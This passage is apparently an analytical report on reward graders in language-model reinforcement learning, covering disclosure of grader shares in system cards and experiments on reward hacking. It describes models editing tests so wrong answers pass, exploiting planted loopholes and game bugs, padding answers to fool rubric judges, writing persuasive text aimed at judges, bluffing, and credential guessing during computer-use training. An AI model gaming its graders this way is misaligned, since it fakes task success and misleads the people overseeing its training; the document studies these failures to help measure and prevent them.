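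The Fable 5.1 card also mentions crowd workers' preferences, which could have trained a reward model that then graded episodes, but Anthropic could also have used them for direct preference optimization or for testing. The guessed credentials the card describes show that some computer-use tasks rewarded an outcome however the model reached it. Both a program that checks only the final state and a judge that sees only the result have this weakness, so an analyst should record the grader type for these environments as "undetermined".

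Anthropic reports that the model's comments about being graded during training were more frequent in agentic coding environments than in alignment environments. This confirms that the run included both kinds of environment, but it doesn't show which supplied more episodes.

Anthropic has also reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The 8% doesn't show the mix of grader types, because a reward function can be a program or a model, and a test suite would ignore the extra text. The figure does suggest that Anthropic can count how rewards worked across a training run. To calculate each grader type's share of episodes, the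 company would only need to label each episode with its grader type.

### Graders that appear only in tests

System cards describe many graders that had no part in training, so an analyst who counted every grader in a card would mostly be counting those used for evaluation. For example, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to search Astra's chains of thought for signs that Astra was adjusting its behavior to suit its evaluators. Anthropic tested resistance to prompt injection in 110 browser environments, where a program checked whether each attack had worked, and states that the model never saw these environments in training.

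A report's failure to mention a grader is also only weak evidence that the grader wasn't used, because an accurate report can still leave things out. Before publishing the card, Anthropic gave an older model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal discussions and asked it to review the alignment section. The review found the draft accurate but had reservations about what it omitted, including some known gaps in the company's audit.

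### How much "mostly verifiable" leaves open

Suppose a developer writes, "We trained on math, software and chat, mostly with verifiable rewards, and also used a model judge for chat." The developer has disclosed that both types of grader were used and which was more common, which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic discloses in the statements above. Suppose an outsider also knows everything about the example mix except the number of groups of each kind.

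"Mostly" means more than half, but the unit is unclear. If it refers to episodes, the judge graded fewer than 50% of them. At that limit, half the episodes would be judge-graded chat and half would be math. Chat would then have 11% of the tokens (one for every eight in math) and 71% of the useful groups (50 for every 20 in math).

If "mostly" refers to tokens, the judge could still grade most of the episodes. Forty chat episodes have as many tokens as one software episode, so programs could grade most of the tokens even if the judge graded almost 40 of every 41 episodes.

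| Unit behind "mostly" | Judge's share of episodes | Judge's share of tokens | Judge's share of useful groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 0–50% | 0–11% | 0–71% |
| Tokens | 0–98% | 0–50% | 0–99% |
| Useful groups | 0–33% | 0–5% | 0–50% |

(The existence claim excludes exactly 0%, and "mostly" excludes the upper limit.)

Because the sentence doesn't name a unit, the judge could have graded anywhere from almost none to about 98% of the episodes. Naming the unit would help more than replacing "mostly" with "overwhelmingly". Even if programs graded more than 90% of the tokens, the judge could have graded up to 82% of the episodes. One software episode has as many tokens as 40 chat episodes, so for every nine software episodes that programs graded, the judge could have graded up to 40 chat episodes.

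All these ranges are for the narrow share. If a model compared every math answer with its reference answer, the broad share could reach 100% in a run without software tasks, and the developer's sentence would still be true of the run's rewards.

### Reading common phrases

Calling a stage "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" doesn't guarantee any minimum share of program grading, since NVIDIA used the name for stages with model judges. If a report doesn't list a stage's graders, the grader type should stay undetermined.

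DeepSeek and Motif Technologies prefer to grade with rules where possible, but the share of tasks graded this way depends on how many a program can grade. The same policy could produce 95% program grading in a run on math and 10% in a run on writing.

If a report only counts the environments that use each type of grader, readers can calculate each type's share of environments but not its share of prompts. Suppose a developer reports 21 environments, 3 of them with a model judge. The judge is used in 14% of the environments, and it grades 14% of the prompts if the developer samples all environments equally. If the developer adds only that every environment supplied at least 1% of the prompts, the judge's share of prompts can be anything from 3% to 82%. Readers could calculate the exact share if the developer also listed the sampling ratios.

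The list of environments can also change between models. Anthropic audited its computer-use environments after discovering the credential guessing and removed the affected ones from future runs. Computer use may therefore make up a different share of a later model's training than it did of Fable 5.1's, even if the published training summary is the same.

The size of a dataset doesn't give its share of training without the number of passes over it, as with NVIDIA's vision-reasoning teacher. Some published sizes also don't separate reinforcement learning from the rest of training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text for all training data combined. This is the top category on the form and has no upper limit.

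### Stated reasons for and against disclosure

In its instructions to the model that reviewed the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gave its general reasons for withholding information. The company did not want to disclose "competitively sensitive information", draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims it had not supported well enough. Otherwise it preferred to be as transparent as possible. It also left out two observations by outside partners because describing them required a third party's approval.

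These reasons apply to the alignment section as a whole, and Anthropic does not say which of them, if any, explains the lack of grader proportions. Competition is the most plausible reason, since competitors could use the proportions to infer where a company focuses its training effort. Misuse is less plausible, because a figure such as "a judge graded 30% of episodes" contains no task, rubric or prompt that someone could use to manipulate the judge.

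Anthropic also says it included "a deeper view of alignment in training environments" in this card because its models had become more capable. Outsiders learned about the credential guessing from this added material.

Outsiders can use even a single reported figure to scrutinize a developer. Redwood Research connected the 8% figure with earlier exposures of chains of thought in the training of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and argued that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the earlier error in Opus 4.6. This criticism depends on how often the problem recurred, which outsiders could know only because Anthropic reported each case.

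### Whether any rule requires it

No law or code in force in 2026 appears to require developers to publish which types of graders they use or what share of training each type graded. The closest public requirement is the summary of training content, a standard form that providers of general-purpose models must complete under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI completed it for GPT-6 Astra on September 2, 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market.

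The form has fields for the kinds and approximate amounts of data, its sources, the web crawlers used, and measures concerning copyright and illegal content, but none for rewards, graders or reinforcement learning environments. The closest is the section on synthetic data, where developers list the models that generated training data. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 there, but these models were not necessarily used as graders. OpenAI also says that experienced professionals helped create data on real-world knowledge work, but not whether they wrote demonstrations, tasks or rubrics. A developer could report its grader shares in an optional field for other information about data processing, but OpenAI entered "N/A" there.

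Other rules concern risk more than training methods. Anthropic has one compliance document for both California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to its description, the document covers how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, which a developer could explain without naming a grader.

Regulators may be able to learn more than the public. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires providers to document their training methods, main design choices and what the model is designed to optimize for, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Thorough documentation would probably mention the reward sources. But Annex XI does not require proportions by grader type, and providers do not have to publish the documentation.

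## What experiments show about exploiting verifiers and judges

Even if a developer disclosed each grader's share of the training mix, readers would not know how easily a model could exploit each grader. Researchers measure this by adding a second check that is not used in training. If the training reward keeps rising while the score on the second check stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the grader. The result is only as reliable as the second check, which in these experiments ranges from exact arithmetic to another language model's judgment.

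### A test that the model could edit

In *Countdown-Code*, a model has to combine a few numbers into an expression that exactly equals a target. It receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and returns edited versions of both. A program runs the returned test and gives a reward of 1 if it passes. The model can therefore earn the reward by solving the problem or by altering the files so that a wrong answer passes. A separate program checks the expression against the original problem, and the researchers counted an episode as exploitation if the test passed but the expression was wrong.

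Of eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained with GRPO, only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test. The other six became better at the arithmetic, although nothing prevented them from editing the files.

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning changed this. The researchers collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers often clean data this way, but about 1.2% of these solutions (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning on them, the six models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the exploitation rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to 80–90%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 96% in the final evaluation.

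When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the problems. All of these runs had the same loophole and used a verifier to grade every episode, yet the exploitation rate ranged from almost nothing to 96%.

The proportion of cheating examples also mattered. The researchers fine-tuned models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model later exploited the test in about 19% of episodes when the proportion was 5%, and in roughly half when it was 10% or 20%. A Llama model of similar size reached about 80% at all three proportions, but more slowly when there were fewer cheating examples.

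The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. Among solutions that passed the visible tests on the HumanEval benchmark, the share that involved cheating rose from 3–4% to 38–41% in two Qwen2.5 models. These figures are less certain, because a language model identified the cheating and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial. Developers can close this loophole by keeping the test out of the model's reach, so the experiment is better evidence of how exploitation starts than of how often it happens in practice.

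### Planted loopholes in games

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested deployed models instead of training new ones. They gave the models text-based games and a simulated file system, and planted loopholes such as a file containing the answer or a bug in the game's code. A program recorded each use of a loophole, so nobody had to interpret the models' behavior.

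In one experiment, five models played three games at five levels of difficulty. The hardest version of the word game Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six, and the hardest Tower of Hanoi had seven disks instead of three. For most models and games, exploitation rose steadily with difficulty.

If the same happens during training, GRPO could amplify it. Honest attempts at a very hard task nearly all fail, so an exploit that passes may be the only success in its group. GRPO gives a lone success extra weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is an inference from the formula, since Roth and colleagues did not train any models.

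Explicitly forbidding exploits reduced them but did not eliminate them. When a model played a series of ten Wordle games and used the loophole once, it almost always used it again.

Across 21 games, 12 models used a loophole in 17.2% of trials on average. The rate was 34.8% for bugs in the game code but only 3.8% for files that let a model insert text into its opponent's instructions. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer file but exploited bugs in 28% of trials, while Grok 4.1 Fast opened the answer file in 56% and exploited bugs in 32%. A model's resistance to one loophole is therefore poor evidence that it will resist another.

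Some of the recorded cases may be innocent. The game instructions gave the models access to the files without forbidding them to explore them, and the program counted simply opening an answer file as exploitation.

### Errors of the judge and gaps in the rubric

A model judge can give an undeserved reward because it misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, chosen as a weak judge, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the judges by having GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the trained model's responses.

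Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the model had just begun to satisfy in the judge's view:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,R}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $R$ is 1 if all three checking models reject it. If a model gains 10 points of new credit and all three checking models reject 4 of them, the rate is 40%.

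| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures are conservative because a credit counts as wrong only if all three models agree that it is. Training larger models did not help. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under GPT-4o-mini also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

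Both judges gave credit for partly met criteria, for points the response never stated, and for a related topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the other judge, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving and reached 0.316.

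The stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. The three checking models preferred the responses of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those of the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

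About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. This probably encouraged long answers full of claims, though the evidence is only a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

### Judges that reason before scoring

The second check can miss the same flaws as the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned in text first. The researchers then used these judges to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, with gpt-oss-120b as the second check.

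All the models trained with non-reasoning judges ended up exploiting them. Most reached their judge's maximum score of 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge only delayed the exploitation. Giving the judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it, and neither did penalizing drift from the original model.

A Llama 3.1 8B model trained with a reasoning judge learned to write text designed to persuade a judge that its response was good, instead of doing what the user asked. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of its responses and found this strategy throughout. The reasoning judges had seemed to solve the problem because gpt-oss-120b also gave high scores to the models they trained. These scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped.

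This strategy still worked on gpt-oss-120b after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. There the 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on creative writing and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Anyone who relied on these scores would have considered the training a success. (Models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not do as well on the benchmark.)

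The difference between judges did not show up in tests on fixed responses. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Reasoning judges led to the same exploitation as non-reasoning judges when they had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

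### Evidence that training tolerates grading errors

Plesner and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about rubric judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They compared 12 judges on medical tasks and fewer on legal and financial tasks. With Gemma 4 26B as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model scored on average 1 point out of 100 below the best result. They estimate that grading with this judge costs 98.8% less than grading with frontier models.

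Plesner and colleagues also report two failures whose causes they did not establish. Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models on 77% of criteria for hard medical tasks, close to Gemma 4 26B's 79%. But when it was the judge for training an 8-billion-parameter model, that model's score on those tasks fell from 0.16 to 0.08. In the other failure, the responses of the smallest model trained with LFM2 24B, a very weak judge, shrank from about 800 tokens to about one.

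Training is similarly robust to errors in unit tests. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes runs in which a fixed share of solutions, chosen at random, got the wrong test result. When this happened to 5% of correct and 5% of incorrect solutions, the model's average test reward peaked at 0.892. With 30% of each, the peak was 0.869. With 50% of each, the results contained no information about the code, yet the peak was still 0.781. Much of the score therefore came from something other than accurate test results, such as the model's ability before training.

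### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in their graders, the length of training and what the second check could detect.

| Study | Grader in training | Second check | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Countdown-Code* | Editable test | Exact arithmetic | 5 passes over 4,000 problems |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Weak or strong rubric judge | Three frontier models, with and without the rubric | At least 450 steps |
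| Liu and colleagues | Reasoning or non-reasoning judge | Larger judge, then reading responses | Up to 1,200 steps |
| Plesner and colleagues | Twelve rubric judges | Three frontier models with the same rubrics | About 50 or 100 steps |

Random errors are much less dangerous than errors a model can learn to cause. A grading error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the expected reward in that case as

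$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

where $r^*$ is the reward the response deserves (0 or 1), $\tilde r$ is the reward it gets, $\rho^+$ is the chance of accepting a wrong response, and $\rho^-$ is the chance of rejecting a correct one. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the constant $\rho^+$ drops out. If the grader accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, a correct response still earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average. The signal is weaker but points the right way.

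A systematic error depends on a feature of the response other than its correctness, such as its format or a particular word. The model can learn to produce that feature, so the error rate can rise during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted random and systematic errors in a program that checked decimal arithmetic. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. So did a rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the model learned to avoid the format.

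Systematic false acceptances did more damage. When the program also accepted answers close to the correct one, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled. In other runs, the program accepted any response containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the word "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate grader. The model still did the arithmetic when it added "Certainly", but with "python" it wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary result. Training can collapse this way even if the grader wrongly accepts very few responses at the start.

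Researchers can run similar tests on judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives a judge known biases to study how those biases trigger exploitation.

The distinction explains why models tolerate random flips in test results, but not why the cheap judges succeeded. Plesner and colleagues used real judges, whose errors can be systematic, instead of injecting random errors.

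Training length more plausibly explains that result. The medical runs of Plesner and colleagues lasted about 100 steps, or 96,000 episodes. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score under the weak judge did not peak until step 200. Liu and colleagues observed a jump in scores only after at least 700,000 episodes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that exploitation of rubric judges begins late in training. But even a short run can be long enough for exploitation, since the near-miss loophole in the arithmetic experiment saturated after about 13,000 episodes. The time needed depends on how easily the model can find the weakness.

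The strength of the second check also matters. Plesner and colleagues had frontier models evaluate the trained models using the same rubrics as in training, so the check could reveal a judge's errors but not a gap in the rubric. On their legal and financial tasks, the average response grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to 4,900, almost the maximum allowed. Mahmoud and colleagues also saw responses grow longer, and judges who were not given the rubric rated them worse. The longer legal and financial answers may have contained useful detail, but Plesner and colleagues did not run a dedicated test for exploitation.

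The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, training with the weak judge still improved the model. The model's peak HealthBench score was only 0.023 below the best score reached with the strong judge, which is within the gap of 1 to 3 points out of 100 that Plesner and colleagues consider acceptable. A weak judge can thus improve a model even when much of the new credit it gives is undeserved.

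### Differences within each grader type

How easily a model can exploit a grader varies widely among verifiers and among model judges, and neither type is inherently safe. Programs that check math answers usually err by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on the MATH-500 benchmark but accepted no wrong ones. Programs that check code can be much more permissive. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, repeated attempts produced a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

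A permissive test suite does not always harm the model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies false acceptances by a real test suite instead of artificial errors. Gupta and Joshi summarize a run with leaky unit tests in which the tests' errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely affected accuracy on separate tests.

Using GPT-4o-mini rather than GPT-OSS-120B as the judge changed the final exploitation rate on medical questions by more than a factor of three. Model graders that compare answers with a reference vary at least as much. When researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases instead of answers, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6% of them on average and Llama-3-70B accepted 81%.

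Program and model graders have different weaknesses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based graders of math answers were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed responses but easier to exploit during training. Models that only classified an answer were much harder to exploit than models that generated text about it. The rule-based graders more often rejected correct answers, especially those from stronger models. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that the choice between the two kinds of grader made little difference to performance when answers were numbers or simple expressions. It made a large difference when answers were complex mathematical objects, where a strong model-based grader became important.

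## Which measure of grader share best predicts exploitation

Exploitability varies so much within each grader type that a type's share of training is not enough to determine the risk of exploitation. The share can still be informative if it is measured in a unit that matches how a model learns an exploit. No published experiment appears to have varied the grader share and compared how well different units predict exploitation, so the best available evidence is about the separate steps in learning an exploit.

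### How a model learns an exploit

| Step | What it depends on | Closest unit |
|---|---|---|
| The model stumbles on the exploit | Number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt contains it | Episodes |
| The exploit scores better than the rest of its group | The other rewards in the group | Advantage |
| The advantage carries weight in the update | Loss averaging and the gradient | Coefficient or gradient share |
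| The habit carries over to other tasks | How many tasks reward the same exploit | Perhaps environments |

The chance of stumbling on an exploit varies widely, and rare exploits can still spread during training, though more slowly. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that wrote stories about an ancient forest and got a hidden reward for using a certain word. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.3% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, or about one story every five steps, and reached 48% by step 100.

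Competition from the intended task also affects how quickly exploitation spreads. In another test, the hidden word took 77 steps to reach half of the responses when the model could gradually improve at the visible task, but only 38 when the visible task was nearly impossible and gave the model almost nothing else to learn from.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. The grader accepted one wrong answer to each problem, so its error rate stayed fixed, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64, the median after training was 11%, and the average was 16% because one of the ten runs collapsed.

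Problems that reject an answer lower its probability on other problems too, because all the problems share the model's parameters. This effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. The fraction of tasks that reward the same trick therefore matters more than the number of environments. For example, splitting chat into more environments does not change how many tasks reward a phrase that fools the judge.

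How far a habit spreads may also depend on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that cheating spread from one coding problem to others much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models after supervised fine-tuning.

### Two groups of 16

Suppose one of 16 software episodes tricks the test suite and the other 15 fail. Under GRPO, the exploit gets an advantage of about 3.9. In a chat group, suppose one response flatters the judge and scores 0.2 above the average of the other 15, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The exploit raises the group's mean by 0.0125 and its standard deviation to 0.108, so its advantage is

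$$A = \frac{0.2 - 0.0125}{0.108} \approx 1.7$$

A single test exploit therefore gets more than twice the advantage of a single judge exploit. With centering only, it would get five times as much (0.94 against 0.19).

Frequency can reverse this order. Suppose the test exploit appears in one of every 2,000 software episodes and the judge exploit in one of every 50 chat responses. With the episode counts of the example mix, and at most one exploit per group, the totals are:

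| Per training step | Test exploit | Judge exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exploits | 0.16 | 9.6 |
| Advantage of each | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Total advantage | 0.6 | 17 |
| Total advantage times tokens | 25,000 | 17,000 |

The judge exploit gets 27 times as much total advantage as the test exploit. But if the training program uses a token mean over the batch, the test exploit is ahead again because its episodes are 40 times as long. An auditor who looked at only advantage, frequency or tokens could worry about the wrong exploit.

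### Predicting which exploit comes first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested several of these factors together. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce, at different low rates, 14 known tricks such as answering a math problem with a single brace or the words "Thought process:". They then trained it with GRPO and reference-based model graders.

Each trick's exposure, calculated before each run, is the number of episodes per step times the trick's frequency times the chance that the grader accepts it. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first trick to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The trick with the highest chance of acceptance spread first in 6 of these runs, and the most frequent trick spread first in 2.

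The next table gives the chance that each score ranked an exploited trick above an unexploited one in the 24 core runs, where 50% is guessing:

| Score | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Frequency times expected advantage | 99.3% |
| Exposure | 97.4% |
| Chance of acceptance | 93.7% |
| Frequency | 84.7% |
| Grader's error rate on ordinary answers | 37.9% |

Expected advantage improved the prediction because exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On those problems, a trick that the grader accepted had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy problems, where many correct answers were also rewarded.

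This is the best direct evidence about what to measure, but it comes from one small model and planted tricks. Without planting, the model produced such tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The scores also predict only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to a trick that the grader accepted more often.

### Forecasting when exploitation sets in

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict when exploitation would become dominant, which they define as the first step at which at least half the episodes cheat. They recorded 325 GRPO runs across 33 training recipes, all on programming problems. In most runs, the model could write its own test function and get full reward for passing it. In the rest, it could memorize the examples shown in the problem.

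A higher rate of cheating before training did not always lead to earlier onset. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of episodes per problem also affected onset. Using more episodes per problem or starting with easy problems could make it earlier. The results on exposure come from comparing tricks within a run, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different recipes, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

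Their simulator, SimHack, gives each problem a probability of a correct solution, a cheat and any other outcome. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes and then updates the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the batch. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the results of eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model.

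SimHack's prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Predicting five real runs of a recipe from five others gave an error of 23.5%. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, perhaps because its runs never reached onset and were all assigned the final step as their value. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of the recipes was 0.85. Problem orders that the researchers designed and chose with the simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders.

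Programs graded every episode in all 325 runs, so the verifier share was always 100%, regardless of the unit used to measure it. The runs began to cheat at very different times, and the share could not have predicted those differences.

### Equal payoffs, opposite outcomes

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards that make bluffing easy. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" always earns $b$, because the reward does not check that verdict. Answering "buggy" earns $r$, but only if the model also gives an input on which the program fails. If the model finds such an input with probability $p$, honesty about a buggy program pays more on average when

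$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

For example, if $b = 0.5$, $r = 0.8$ and $p = 0.6$, an honest attempt earns 0.48 on average and a bluff earns 0.5, so the ratio is 0.96. In seven settings covering logic, code and math, no run that started with a ratio above 1 ended with the model almost always bluffing.

When the ratio started below 1, the outcome could depend on whether the reward responded to improvement. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with $p$ fixed at the model's value before training. On a logic task with a starting ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the checker became less honest at first, then recovered to 68–85% honest answers. All four trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing. Unlike the lottery, the checker rewarded better attempts, so $p$ rose from 0.77 to about 0.86 and lifted the ratio above 1.

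Both rewards had the same tasks, number of episodes and starting payoff, so measuring grader share at the start could not have distinguished them. An average over the whole run would also hide the effect of order. On a harder logic task, models that first trained under a more generous reward stayed at least 67% honest at a payoff that reduced other models' honesty to 4–15%.

The runs used centered advantages. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by the standard deviation would lower the threshold for one of their models to $r = b$. Normalization can therefore change which behavior comes to dominate, as well as how much weight each grader has.

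### The units as risk indicators

| Unit | Best argument for it | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | A habit can spread further if it earns reward in many settings | Relabeling changes the count, and one weakness may affect many environments |
| Tasks | Each task is a possible place for a loophole | A task that training never draws teaches nothing |
| Episodes | Each episode is a chance to discover an exploit | Exploits differ greatly in how often a model produces them |
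| Generated tokens | Long agent episodes leave more room for tampering | A 40,000-token episode may still get only one reward |
| Useful groups | Only groups with varying rewards teach the model | One exploit can make a group of failures useful, so a count from before its discovery misses the danger |
| Reward variance | It shows where the model can still gain reward | It depends on the reward scale and includes honest differences in quality |
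| Coefficient share | It accounts for advantages and loss averaging | It gives honest successes and exploits the same credit |
| Gradient share | It comes closest to the actual update | It is costly, and a large gradient need not teach the model much |

Episode share is the best simple measure of the risk that a model will discover an exploit. Once an exploit has appeared, coefficient share is more useful because it reflects how strongly the training program reinforces each episode. Neither measure distinguishes a grader that rewards good work from one that rewards cheating.

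Experiments that change the graders come close to testing these units, but do not compare them. *VerIF* (2025) compares code checks, a model judge and a combination of both for instruction following. Reward rose faster with the judge alone, possibly because the judge was easier to exploit. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) added judge-graded training on a set of written principles to a run on exploitable coding tasks. The principles included never gaming an evaluation, but the added training did not reduce cheating on separate coding tests.

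Egashira and colleagues varied how often an accurate checker replaced a flawed one on the same arithmetic problems, though both graders were programs. They found that the share of accurate grading needed depended on the flaw. Using the accurate checker once every 10 steps mostly solved the problem when the flaw only made learning stall. When the flaw made performance collapse, once every 10 steps was too little, but every second step was enough.

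Researchers could test this directly by changing the number of judged episodes in a mixed run and, separately, the weight of those episodes in the loss. They could then compare how well the judge's share of episodes and its share of loss weight predict exploitation.

### An exploit-weighted measure

The evidence suggests a measure that nobody appears to have tested: the share of positive advantage that goes to responses a stronger, independent check rejects. This proposal is an inference from the studies above. For grader type $k$, it is

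$$e_k = \frac{\sum_{j:\,c(j)=k} \omega_j A_j^{+} X_j}{\sum_j \omega_j A_j^{+}}$$

Here $A_j^{+}$ is the advantage of episode $j$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, $X_j$ is 1 if the stronger check rejects the response and 0 if it accepts, and $\omega_j$ is the episode's total weight under the run's averaging rule.

Suppose the stronger check rejects responses with 1% of the positive advantage in math, 10% in software and 10% in chat. If every advantage in the example mix's useful groups is +1 or −1, the results are:

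| Loss averaging | Math | Software | Chat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode mean | 0.3% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Token mean over the batch | 0.3% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 7.6% |

The totals are similar, but an auditor would start with the judge in the first case and the test suite in the second. The closest published measure is Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate, which weights newly credited criteria by their importance in the rubric rather than by their effect on the update.

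The independent check is necessary. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a complete training record cannot in general reveal which accepted responses are wrong, because the record looks the same whether they are right or wrong. They also trained a small model with a grader that checked only the last two digits of its answers. The grader accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the final model's answers were correct. Those audits gave the true answer, but a stronger judge used instead could be wrong.

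An analyst can check fewer responses by sampling them in proportion to $\omega_j A_j^{+}$. Checking 100 responses from each grader type at ten points in a run takes 1,000 checks per type. If three models each check ten rubric criteria separately, the chat responses alone need 30,000 model calls. With 100 responses and a rejection rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a warning sign that needs no outside judges. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the analyst measures how much less likely those answers are without the rubric. In four runs, the change in this gap closely followed the stronger judges' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). This measure could help an analyst decide when to run a full check.

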